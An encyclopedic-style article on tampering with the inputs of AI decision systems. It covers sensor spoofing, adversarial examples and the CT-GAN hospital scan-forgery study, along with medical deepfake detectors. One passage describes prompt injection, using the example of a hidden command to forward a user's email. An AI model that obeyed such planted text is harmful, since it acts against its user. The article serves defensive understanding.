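# Adversarial tampering with the inputs of AI decision systems

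## Tampering with the data an AI system reads

Input tampering means deliberately changing what an AI system reads while it is in use, without altering the model. An attacker might put stickers on a road sign, broadcast a false navigation signal, edit a scan in a hospital archive or hide a sentence in a web page. The software then runs as designed but makes the wrong decision. The problem is older than AI, since any automatic process that acts on a measurement is vulnerable to it. Machine learning has widened the problem, partly because models can misread inputs that look normal to people and because software agents now act on text written by strangers.

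A simple first example is a suspected case from April 2026 that involved no AI. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, a trader staked $119 that the temperature in Paris on 15 April would pass about 18°C (64°F). The weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport, whose reading settled the bet, logged an abrupt spike, and the trader made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that bettors profited from unexpected spikes twice that month. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that Météo-France, the national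 weather service, examined the sensor data, inspected the station and then filed a complaint with airport police. Police were still investigating in late April, and online theories about a hairdryer or a lighter were guesses.

### From the world to an action

Suppose an AI model had read that thermometer and decided how much electricity to buy. The steps would be much the same. A sensor turns what happens in the world into numbers, a network carries them, a database stores them, a model reads them and an action follows. This sequence is called the pipeline. An attacker can change the scene, the signal or the record before the data reach the model.

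The scene is whatever the sensor observes. If someone did warm the air around the Paris thermometer, they tampered with the scene, and the instrument measured the warm air correctly. The Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks* page describes a clearer case, in which the artist Simon Weckert moved 99 second-hand smartphones along a street in a handcart. He needed no access to Google's computers to make Google Maps turn the street from green to red, indicating a traffic jam when there was no traffic.

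The signal is the energy that carries information from the scene to the sensor, such as radio waves from navigation satellites or the laser light that returns to a driverless car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance. Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. Jamming means drowning out the true signal so that the sensor gets no usable reading. Either way the attacker usually has to be within range, but need not touch the receiver. (A thermometer barely has a signal separate from its scene, so the distinction matters much more for some sensors than for others.)

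The record is the data after measurement, such as a file, a network message or a database row. Attackers generally need to get into someone's computer systems to change it, as in CT-GAN, a demonstration in which researchers altered CT scans inside a hospital network. Repeating the measurement can expose this kind of tampering, because a new scan of the patient would differ from the forged file. It doesn't help when the physical object itself was altered, since a new photograph of a doctored road sign would still show the doctored sign.

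Software agents blur these boundaries because much of their environment consists of records. Anyone who can publish a web page can change what a browsing agent finds, without breaking into anything. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this capability "resource control" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An attacker with resource control can modify documents or pages that a model will read at runtime.

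### Five forms of tampering

Alteration changes part of a genuine input, for example by erasing a tumour from a scan or changing the account number on an invoice. Fabrication creates the whole input, such as a satellite image of a building that doesn't exist. An investigator may detect an altered image by finding the original or a mismatch between the edited patch and its surroundings, but a wholly fabricated image has neither.

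In a replay attack, an attacker presents old data as current, for example by replacing a live camera feed with yesterday's footage of an empty corridor. The footage is unaltered and comes from the right camera, so only its implied time is false.

Planted text is text that an attacker places where a language model will read it. The attack is usually called prompt injection, which here covers both text that the model follows, such as a hidden command to forward a user's email, and text that it only treats as true, such as a false statement in a product review. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models taking in data and instructions through one channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that someone typed where data belonged.

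The remaining form, the small perturbation, produces what researchers call an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model misreads it. A person often would not notice the change or would ignore it, so an adversarial example, unlike an ordinary forgery, does not have to show a person anything false. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye, only one of which the network labels correctly.

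A single attack can take more than one form. For example, stickers on a road sign alter the scene and may also act as an adversarial example. A great deal of research has studied small perturbations, but attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords). Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the academic literature.

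### How the subject developed

Engineers in separate fields dealt with false data before anyone studied it as one subject. Power-grid operators have long used statistical checks to detect faulty meters, and these seemed likely to catch malicious readings too. *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) presented a class of attack that gets past them. In navigation, Scott's *Spoofing* quotes a 2001 US Department of Transportation report warning that GPS would become "a tempting target" as civil infrastructure came to depend on it. Todd Humphreys built the first publicly recognised GPS spoofer in 2008, according to the University of Texas radionavigation laboratory where he works (RNL, 2026). Attacks on learned classifiers are also older than their fame suggests. Vassilev and colleagues date early instances to 1988 and cite work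 from 2004 on evading spam filters.

Deep neural networks entered this history in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" while studying networks that classify images. Until then it had seemed safe to assume that a tiny change to a picture would leave the network's answer alone, because it leaves the object in the picture alone. They tested this by looking for the smallest change that would break it. Write *x* for the image, *f* for the classifier and *l* for a wrong label. The problem is to find the smallest change *r* such that

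*f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

where *x* + *r* must still be a valid image, and where the size of *r* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. For every network they studied, and every sample, they found a change that was hard to see and that produced a misclassification. In one set of examples, a well-known network called AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich".

Random noise harms a classifier far less than crafted changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Crafted changes about sixteen times smaller reduced its accuracy to zero. Because the networks tolerated large disturbances in most directions, a test with random noise would almost never find the particular directions in which tiny changes made them fail.

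The other finding, which matters more for security, was that an image crafted against one network often fooled another, even one trained on entirely different images. Among the digit classifiers, images made for one model produced error rates from 2% to 87% on the others. An attacker might therefore develop an attack on a substitute network without access to the real target. The conditions favoured the attacker, though, because the researchers had full access to the networks for which they crafted the images and changed pixel values directly, with no printer, camera or weather to alter the image. The experiments showed that the weakness exists, but not how easily an outsider could exploit it.

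### What input tampering leaves out

The NIST taxonomy separates attacks at the training stage, which include poisoning, from attacks at the deployment stage. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, and in model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters. The resulting model remains defective even when its inputs have not been tampered with. Input tampering does not require poisoning the model first and leaves the model itself unchanged. Once the false input is gone, the model answers as it did before, although an agent that saved the false data to memory may read it again.

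In model extraction, often called model stealing, an attacker queries a model to learn about its architecture or parameters, without changing anyone else's inputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since knowledge of a model helps an attacker craft inputs against it.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger during training and later presents it in an input. This falls outside the definition used here, even though it involves tampering with an input, because the attacker has also changed the model. "Knowledge base poisoning" fits the definition despite its name, because the attacker adds a document to the collection that a language model searches for answers and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

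The taxonomy is also narrower than input tampering, because it covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Conventional intrusions are covered by other taxonomies. For example, an intruder could replace a healthy patient's scan with a convincing image of a tumour. A model that reports a tumour has classified that image correctly, so a more robust model would give the same result.

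### Threat models

Whether an attack is serious depends on who could carry it out. A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and must avoid.

An attacker may want a particular wrong answer, any wrong answer, or no answer at all, which is what jamming achieves. Attackers also differ in their physical and digital access, which ranges from a public street to the inside of a hospital network. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' knowledge on the field's standard scale. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data; a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send it queries; a gray-box attacker falls in between. The researchers consider black-box attacks the most practical, and justify the white-box assumption as a test against the worst case. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and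 adjusts to it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have a history of publishing defences that stronger attacks then broke.

Their taxonomy has no separate heading for what an attacker must avoid, but real attacks often depend on it. A forged scan may have to get past a radiologist, while text hidden in a document only has to escape a reader who was probably never going to look for it. If the suspicion about the Paris thermometer is right, the culprit needed to know which station settled the bet but nothing about any model. The weak point would have been avoiding detection, because neighbouring stations recorded different temperatures, though the bet still paid out.

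### Integrity, authenticity and truth

Data have integrity if nobody has changed them since a stated moment, usually when they were recorded or signed. They are authentic if they come from the source they are supposed to come from, and true if they match the world. People often infer one of these properties from another, which is a serious mistake because authentication (checking, usually by cryptography, who produced data and whether they have changed since) can establish integrity and authenticity but not truth.

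Weckert's handcart shows that authentic data can still mislead. The phones were real, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone altered their reports on the way to Google, yet there was no traffic jam. Likewise, a cryptographic signature on the Paris readings would have correctly certified that the official station had logged the spike. Replayed footage can also pass a signature check, unless the system checks when the camera recorded it.

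Altered data can also be accurate. A photograph compressed to save space no longer matches the original file bit for bit, but it may still be an accurate picture. Evidence that an input is true has to come from elsewhere, mainly from corroboration, which means checking the input against a source that the same attacker is unlikely to control. Bubblemaps did this when it compared the airport's reading with those of other stations.

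In the NIST taxonomy, an "integrity violation" means forcing an AI system to misperform in the way the attacker wants. The term describes the system's behaviour, so it can apply even when nobody has changed the data since the sensor recorded them.

### Measuring a detector

A tampering detector usually gives each input a score and flags inputs that score above a threshold chosen by its operator. The invented counts below show one detector's results on 1,000 inputs at one threshold.

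| | Tampered | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of tampered inputs that the detector flags, which here is 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags, which is 45 of 900, or 5%. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%.

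Lowering the threshold catches more tampering but raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve is the AUC. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random tampered input above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The table records results at only one threshold, which is not enough to calculate an AUC. Because an AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, it doesn't show how well a detector will work at the one in use. Two detectors with equal AUCs can perform very differently at the low false alarm rates that a busy hospital or control room would need.

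The base rate is the proportion of a detector's inputs that have been tampered with, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. At that rate, a third of the inputs it flags (45 of 135) are genuine, and that share grows as tampering becomes rarer, even if the detector stays just as good.

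## CT scans altered inside a hospital network

A CT scan passes through several computers before a doctor reads it. The scanner's workstation sends the images to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the hospital's central archive for scans. A radiologist then opens the scan on another computer, and software that screens for disease can retrieve it from the same archive.

The scan travels as a DICOM file. DICOM, short for Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine, is an international standard first published in 1993 that lets equipment from different manufacturers exchange images. A DICOM file holds the picture and details such as the patient's name, the date and the scanner's settings. The standard also defines the network messages that machines use to search each other's records and to fetch or store images. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*,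 note that DICOM's designers worked when hospital networks were isolated from the internet, and assumed the network could be trusted.

A radiologist sees the patient's lungs only through the scan file, so a convincing change made anywhere between the scanner and the reading screen can lead a competent radiologist to the wrong diagnosis. Screening software, which a hospital may use as a second opinion, is a poor safeguard. If it analyzes the same altered file, a result that matches the radiologist's is no evidence that the file is genuine.

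### The CT-GAN experiment

To test whether an attacker could exploit this, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built a program that adds lung nodules (small round growths, the larger of which may be cancerous) to a CT scan or removes them. The program uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, in which one generates fake images and the other classifies images as real or fake. After training on a public collection of lung scans, the program could replace a small block of a scan with invented tissue that fitted the surrounding anatomy. CT-GAN automated work that a forger would otherwise have to do by hand, convincingly in three dimensions and perhaps in the short time before a radiologist opened the file.

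With a hospital's full permission, the researchers also carried out a penetration test, an attempt to break into its systems. They got into the radiology department and placed a device on the network between a CT scanner and the archive. They then scanned a medical dummy and confirmed that they could intercept the images, which crossed the network unencrypted. One of the two transmissions was nominally encrypted, but its contents were still readable. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the hospital and its PACS supplier.

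The hospital test showed that an attacker could reach a scan. A separate experiment tested whether the forgeries would fool anyone. The researchers used scans from the public collection and hired three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. They also tested a lung cancer screening model that had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a $1 million competition.

In the first trial the radiologists read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the experiment. The program had added nodules to 30 of the scans and removed them from 30 scans of cancer patients. The other 20 were genuine, and half of those showed cancer. The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to identify the tampering in 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan.

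In the first trial, the radiologists and the model between them gave the correct diagnosis in 39 of 40 readings of genuine scans from patients with cancer and in all 40 readings of genuine scans from patients without it. They were nearly always wrong on the altered scans, where the attack's reported success rate was 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it. The radiologists agreed that a third of the added nodules needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, some noise where the program had removed a nodule.

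After the warning, the reported success rates were 70% for adding cancer and 90% for removing it. The radiologists' accuracy was 61% at detecting added nodules and 39% at detecting removals. They also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers. One radiologist recognized several of the fakes by a pattern, which Mirsky and colleagues took as a sign that training radiologists could stop some attacks.

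### Two sets of figures

The paper's introduction gives different success rates: 99% and 94% before the warning, and 60% and 87% after it. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the results section may count the screening model as a fourth reader. The introduction attributes its figures to the radiologists alone, and adding a fourth reader that the attack fooled every time makes the averages match the results section exactly.

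The percentages below are the published ones. The counts in brackets are the ones that would produce them.

| Tampering | Three radiologists | With the model as a fourth reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added, no warning | 99% (89 of 90) | 99.2% (119 of 120) |
| Cancer removed, no warning | 94% (85 of 90) | 95.8% (115 of 120) |
| Cancer added, after warning | 60% (9 of 15) | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Cancer removed, after warning | 87% (13 of 15) | 90% (18 of 20) |

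If this explanation is right, the introduction's figures better show the effect of a warning, because nobody can warn the model. Among the radiologists, the attack's success rate for added cancers fell from 99% to 60%, a larger drop than the results section suggests.

In the paper's detailed table of the first trial, the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans from which it had been removed, and the model missed it in 26 of 30 (87%). These counts match neither of the other two sets of percentages, and they contradict the statement that the attack fooled the model completely. All of these figures support the conclusion that removal usually worked, but the decimal places are not very reliable.

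### How far the results reach

Three radiologists are too few to show how the profession would perform, and none had more than seven years of experience. The results after the warning are even less certain. Nine successes in 15 readings give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 80%, and even that is too narrow because it assumes the readings were independent, when all three radiologists saw the same five scans.

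The trial conditions also favoured the attacker in some ways. The program was trained on the same public collection that supplied the trial scans, so the trials did not test it on images from an unfamiliar hospital. The added nodules averaged 14.4 mm across, large enough to concern a radiologist who thought they were real. Radiologists in a clinic may also have earlier scans and a medical history for comparison, and the paper does not indicate that those in the trials had either.

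In another respect, the second trial was easier than real life. Half of its 20 scans were altered, and the radiologists knew to look for tampering. Altered scans would presumably be very rare in a hospital, so a radiologist who raised false alarms at the same rate there would be wrong about nearly every scan they flagged.

The screening model is old now, but a better cancer detector would still report a realistic fake nodule and miss a tumour that the attacker had erased without trace. A newer model might do better where the erasure was imperfect. This reasoning does not apply to software built specifically to detect altered scans, which these trials did not include.

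Mirsky and colleagues expected the attack to work on MRI scans and on other conditions, such as blood clots and brain tumours, but they tested it only on lung nodules in CT scans.

They also did not measure harm to patients, which would probably differ between the two kinds of tampering. A patient with an added nodule would be frightened and might undergo an invasive procedure, but a repeat scan or biopsy could reveal the mistake. A patient whose cancer had been removed from the scan might have no further tests until symptoms appeared. The warning was also least effective against removal.

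### How exposed the servers are

The hospital test required someone to enter the building, but many DICOM servers are connected to the public internet and can be reached from anywhere. In an analysis for the security company TrendAI, Huq and Alves used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to count 3,627 such servers in more than 100 countries in November and December 2025. Only five, or 0.14%, used the port (a numbered channel for network connections) reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic. Encryption can also run on other ports, so the share using encryption may be slightly higher.

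TrendAI's figure calls for some caution because the company sells products to protect such systems, but an academic survey produced a similar total. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in January 2026 and at first found 6,646 apparent DICOM hosts. They discarded 2,625 of these (39%) as probably not medical systems, including honeypots, which imitate vulnerable machines to record attacks, and hosts that responded on implausibly many ports. Of the 4,021 that remained, 42 refused a connection. The other 3,979 accepted one without requiring credentials, and none of them used encryption.

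The two totals are close, but they may cover rather different machines. Huq and Alves could not identify the software on 1,175 of their servers, about a third, because those servers didn't send a standard software identifier. Yaben and colleagues discarded 1,194 hosts that lacked this identifier. They treated its absence as a sign of a honeypot because the standard requires it and a widely used decoy omits it. Huq and Alves screened for honeypots using other tests, so it's unclear how many decoys remain in their count. The ports scanned also affect the count. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) found just over 30 systems in the UK by checking only the oldest DICOM port, whereas Huq and Alves counted 75 there across several ports.

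Neither total is a count of vulnerable hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several more to clinics, although their ownership data were incomplete. About half the services they reached in January were unreachable by April. They think this was mostly because addresses had changed or the systems were temporary. For ethical reasons, they never tried to fetch or store an image, so they inferred rather than demonstrated that an outsider could alter records. However, they cite an earlier survey by Yazdanmehr that found more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 exposed servers, so the exposed machines are not all empty test systems.

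### Evidence of real attacks

Mirsky and colleagues list reasons why someone might alter a scan, including insurance fraud, extortion and forcing a politician out of office, but they report no case of anyone doing so to a patient. The 2026 survey by Yaben and colleagues doesn't report one either. A case could exist without appearing in research like this, and a successful forgery might never be discovered, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

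*DICOMHawk* (Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from decoys, which were imitation DICOM servers on a university network and in cloud data centres in New York and Frankfurt. Over 424 days, with a gap in the records in late 2025, the servers logged 9,889 connections but only 93 commands. Of these commands, 66 checked that the server was responding, 26 searched the patient records and one requested a particular study. Nobody tried to store an image. More than half the searches came from one address at an academic institution, which the researchers think was running a long-term survey of the internet.

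So strangers who find exposed servers seem interested mainly in what they contain, and few show even that much interest. The decoys provide much weaker evidence about an attacker who wants to change one person's diagnosis. Such an attacker would target the hospital that held that person's scan, and, as Elzer and colleagues acknowledge, none of their decoys was in a dedicated healthcare environment.

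### Encryption and digital signatures

The DICOM standard has had defences against this kind of tampering for about 25 years. According to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020), the standard added rules for encrypted connections in 2000 and for digital signatures in 2001.

The encrypted connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web browsing. It prevents anyone between two machines from reading their messages or changing them unnoticed. If the hospital had configured it properly, TLS should have defeated the interception in the penetration test. But TLS protects a scan only in transit, so it would not stop an intruder who had already broken into the archive or the radiologist's computer.

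A digital signature stays with the file. The scanner, or a device next to it, calculates a short fingerprint of the image and signs it with a secret key. Any machine that later receives the file can check whether the image still matches the signed fingerprint. This would reveal changes made in the archive or on the network, but it would not show that the scanner had recorded the patient correctly.

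A more practical weakness of signatures is that an attacker can remove them. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that in a hospital that handles both signed and unsigned images, an altered scan with no signature would not attract attention. Signatures protect scans reliably only when the receiving software rejects unsigned ones, and a hospital can hardly require this while some of its scanners cannot sign. Machines along the route may also invalidate a signature by processing the image for legitimate reasons. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.2 2019e* (2019), the part of the standard on product conformance, therefore requires manufacturers to declare when their products preserve, verify or replace signatures.

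Watermarks, which hide a signal in the image itself, are harder to remove. But they degrade the picture, and Eichelberg and colleagues note that nobody has standardised them.

Hospitals rarely use these defences, partly because the standard makes them optional. Under NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), a product "may claim conformance" to one or more of the secure connection profiles. According to Eichelberg and colleagues, hospitals have little reason to demand security features that most of their other equipment lacks, and manufacturers have little reason to build features that few customers request. A hospital can still add encryption to an older machine by putting a gateway in front of it. Signatures are harder to add because the equipment that creates the image and the equipment used to read it must both support them.

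Both defences also depend on certificates, digital documents that tie a cryptographic key to a particular machine. A hospital has to issue these to equipment from many manufacturers and renew them before they expire. In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues found no widely accepted standard for automatically issuing and renewing certificates in a PACS. They also found that much of the research on sharing medical images assumed the hospital's internal network was safe and considered security only once an image left the hospital.

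Manufacturers' and hospitals' habits make the problem worse. After the penetration test, Mirsky and colleagues asked the hospital's PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, about the missing encryption. The company replied that its hospitals did not enable encryption within their PACS because "it is not common practice". The researchers had also not seen a PACS that used digital signatures, although some suppliers offered them.

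Little seems to have changed by 2026, at least in the software that Yaben and colleagues examined. They installed six products from five vendors and found that none enforced authentication for DICOM connections or encrypted images in storage or in transit. When they contacted vendors about the exposed servers, most were resistant or sceptical, blamed customers for misconfiguring the software, or refused to acknowledge weaknesses.

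### What the FDA asks for

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that meets the legal definition of one. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, describes what manufacturers should build and what evidence they should submit for review. It recommends that devices verify the integrity of all incoming data, both stored and transmitted, and confirm that it comes from a known and trusted source. It also recommends that manufacturers decide in advance how a device will respond when authentication fails. A lung-screening program that followed this advice would check each scan before analysing it and respond as planned if the check failed.

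The FDA warns manufacturers not to rely on ordinary error-detecting codes, which catch accidental corruption but not deliberate changes. It also distinguishes integrity from validity, and recommends checking, where appropriate, that incoming values fall within safe limits. This check may catch an unsafe dose setting sent to an infusion pump, but it would do little against a forged scan, because a realistic nodule has ordinary pixel values.

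These are recommendations, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does impose binding duties on makers of "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, supply security updates, list their software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. The FDA explains that these duties apply to companies that submit a new or modified device for review. They do not require a hospital to turn on encryption, and they do not cover an old scanner unless someone files a new application for it.

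## Fake X-rays and altered scans: what people and detectors can spot

The CT-GAN trials tested three radiologists on one kind of forgery. A larger study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in March 2026, tested whether radiologists can recognize X-rays generated entirely by AI. It involved 17 radiologists from six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them fake, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, the society that owns the journal. GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, generated 77 fakes of various parts of the body. RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator developed at Stanford, produced the other 55.

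The radiologists first rated the quality of the GPT-4o fakes and 77 real X-rays and diagnosed each one, without knowing the study's purpose. The researchers then told them that some images were synthetic and asked them to sort real from fake. They later repeated this task with the RoentGen images.

### What the 41% measures

The 41% featured in press coverage of the study is the share of radiologists who noticed that there were fakes, though it is easily mistaken for the share of fakes they caught. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, gives the count as seven of 17. Those seven may each have recognized one fake or dozens. The abstract describes them as noticing "spontaneously", which is a little generous, since the researchers had asked whether anything looked unusual. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence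 interval is wide, at roughly 22% to 64%.

Once they knew about the fakes, the radiologists classified 75% of the GPT-4o set correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Their average on the RoentGen set was 70%. The 75% can't be compared directly with the earlier 41%, because the 41% counted people rather than images, and guessing would have classified 50% of the images correctly.

In *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, Hall (2026) quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five generated X-rays went undetected. If that refers to the GPT-4o set, the radiologists must also have mistaken about 30% of the real X-rays for fakes, since catching 80% of the fakes and passing 70% of the real ones averages to 75% accuracy.

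Other tests of specialists have produced similar scores. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested a radiologist, a pathologist and a gastroenterologist on images from their own fields, and the three scored between 68% and 74%. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a separate study with about the same result.

Tordjman and colleagues also gave the sorting task to four language models. On the GPT-4o images, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 57%. The two OpenAI models did best on these images, which also came from an OpenAI model, and Hall reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on images from RoentGen. All four models are now old, so their scores don't reliably indicate how well current models would do.

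### Experience and visual signs

The radiologists had between 0 and 40 years of experience, and those with more were no better at spotting fakes. The study did not establish why. One plausible reason is that radiologists get feedback on disease, from biopsies and later scans, but almost never learn whether an image was fake. Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, reports that 76% of the participants had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays. The skill that experience does build was of little use here, because the fakes showed their diseases clearly. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, diagnostic accuracy was about 92% on real and generated images alike. (A group of 17 is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience.)

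Radiologists who specialize in bones and joints did better than the others. That fits, since the most common sign of a fake was unnaturally smooth bone with an outer layer of even thickness, which Hall says the radiologists noted in 47% of cases. They noted uniform grain in 35% and odd soft tissue in 30%. Tordjman describes the fakes as looking "too perfect", with very straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures that often crossed only one side of the bone.

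These are the faults of one generator from 2025, and newer ones may not share them. In July 2026, *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four radiologists on 1,280 fake chest X-rays from two newer commercial models, mixed with 320 real ones. The radiologists caught only 45% of the fakes but recognized 92% of the real images as real. They were much less willing to call an image fake than Tordjman's group seems to have been, which accounts for a good part of the difference. The average of the two rates is 69%, not far below 75%.

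### Invented images and edited ones

Wang and colleagues made half of their fakes from a text description alone. For the other half, they also gave the model a real X-ray of a healthy person of the same sex and similar age. The radiologists caught 56% of the fakes made from text but only 34% of those based on a real X-ray. Wang and colleagues think the real image supplied believable anatomy and grain, so the model had less to generate from scratch.

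The radiologists varied widely in how many of the harder fakes they caught. The paper's counts imply that the one with four years of experience caught 12%, while those with 13, 16 and 20 years caught 51%, 30% and 43%. When the researchers placed each missed fake beside a real X-ray of the same disease, the radiologists picked out the fake about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A clinic would rarely have a matching image, though a patient's earlier X-rays might partly substitute for one.

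The models redrew the whole image even when they started from a real X-ray. The structural similarity between these fakes and their starting images averaged 0.68 for one model and 0.61 for the other, where 1 means identical. CT-GAN replaced only a small block of a scan.

An invented image carries its generator's traces everywhere, so detection software can add up weak evidence from the whole picture. In a locally altered scan, nearly all the evidence points to a genuine image, so averaging over the whole scan may hide the forged part. A detector can compare the forged part with its genuine surroundings, but only if it examines small regions separately.

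### What detectors look for

Most detectors rely on traces left by the scanner or generator that produced an image rather than on what the image shows. A real scanner leaves characteristic noise, and a generator leaves its own patterns. These traces are often easier to isolate in the frequency domain, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad shading (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies).

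Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *The K-Space Signature*, use this approach on MRI scans of the brain. For a scan *V* they calculate the Fourier transform *F*(*V*), which gives the strength of each wave, and then

*P* = ln(1 + |*F*(*V*)|²).

They subtract the average *P* of the genuine scans in their training set. Because brains are broadly similar, this removes much of the anatomy, and what remains mostly reflects the scanner or generator. Their classifier separated real scans from wholly generated ones with more than 99% accuracy.

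Generated CT images have similar traces. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *CTForensics* that the energy in real CT slices fades smoothly towards the high frequencies. Generated slices had streaks and uneven patches of high-frequency energy, which differed between generators.

Forged nodules need a more local search, since a nodule occupies only a few of a scan's many slices. Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, describe a detector that first cuts each slice into small overlapping squares, called patches. A neural network converts patch *n* into a list of numbers, *h*ₙ, and the detector combines these into a summary of the slice:

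*s* = Σ *α*ₙ*h*ₙ.

The weights *α*ₙ add up to 1, and the detector learns how to set them during training. This weighting, called attention, lets a few suspicious patches outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. HexMIL then weights the slices too, so that a few suspicious slices can dominate the score of a block of 32. The scan's score is that of its most suspicious block. Multiplying the patch weights by the slice weights produces a map of where the suspected forgery lies.

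### Why new generators cause trouble

A detector trained to separate real images from fake ones can use any consistent difference between them. If every fake in training came from the same generator, the detector can rely on that generator's streaks or noise, and nothing in the training favours a more general sign of forgery.

In the CTForensics experiments, Li, Tan and colleagues trained several detectors on 23,000 real CT slices and 23,000 slices from one generator, HA-GAN. They then tested the detectors on HA-GAN and nine generators not used in training. ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, scored 99.98% on HA-GAN but 50% on four of the others. Half the slices in each test were real, so labeling every slice real would also have scored 50%.

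The researchers' own detector, which combines local texture with frequency patterns, averaged 96.0% across the ten generators, compared with 86.5% for the best earlier method. Its worst result was 80.8% on MedSyn, where ResNet-50 scored 100%. Some of the same people built MedSyn and HA-GAN, so the two generators may leave similar traces.

The new detector's errors on MedSyn came mainly from where its threshold was set, since it still ranked nearly all the fakes above the real slices. An operator could have moved the threshold using some labelled MedSyn images, but would not have such images for a generator they didn't know existed.

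These scores also warrant caution because all the real slices, in training and testing, came from one collection, CT-RATE. Two of the ten sets of fakes were altered scans from another team's dataset, so a detector could have done well on them partly by telling CT-RATE images from other scans rather than by detecting forgeries.

The three specialists' images came from MedForensics, a dataset that covers more of medicine. Its 116,000 images are of six kinds, including ultrasound and endoscopy, and its fakes come from twelve generators. The detector that Li, Xing and colleagues built with it averaged 91.6% on test images from the same twelve generators as its training images. It scored 86.6% on retinal images from an unfamiliar generator.

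### HexMIL on unfamiliar forgeries

Pontorno and colleagues tested HexMIL on local alterations from generators it had not encountered. They used M3DSynth, a collection of 8,577 CT scans in which three generators had added or removed lung nodules, along with CT-GAN's forgeries. They trained the detector on one generator's forgeries at a time and tested it on those of the other three. The table gives the AUC for each combination, multiplied by 100 so that 50 is chance.

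| Training forgeries | Tested on pix2pix | Tested on CycleGAN | Tested on diffusion model | Tested on CT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pix | – | 91.6 | 99.3 | 88.4 |
| CycleGAN | 97.1 | – | 98.3 | 94.2 |
| Diffusion model | 98.7 | 90.1 | – | 90.5 |
| CT-GAN | 85.1 | 86.4 | 84.2 | – |

HexMIL averages 92.0, compared with 82.9 for ManTraNet, the best earlier method, and 62.1 for HP-FCN, the weakest. HexMIL therefore transfers to new generators much better than its predecessors, but its performance still depends on the training data. It did worst on the other generators when trained on CT-GAN's forgeries.

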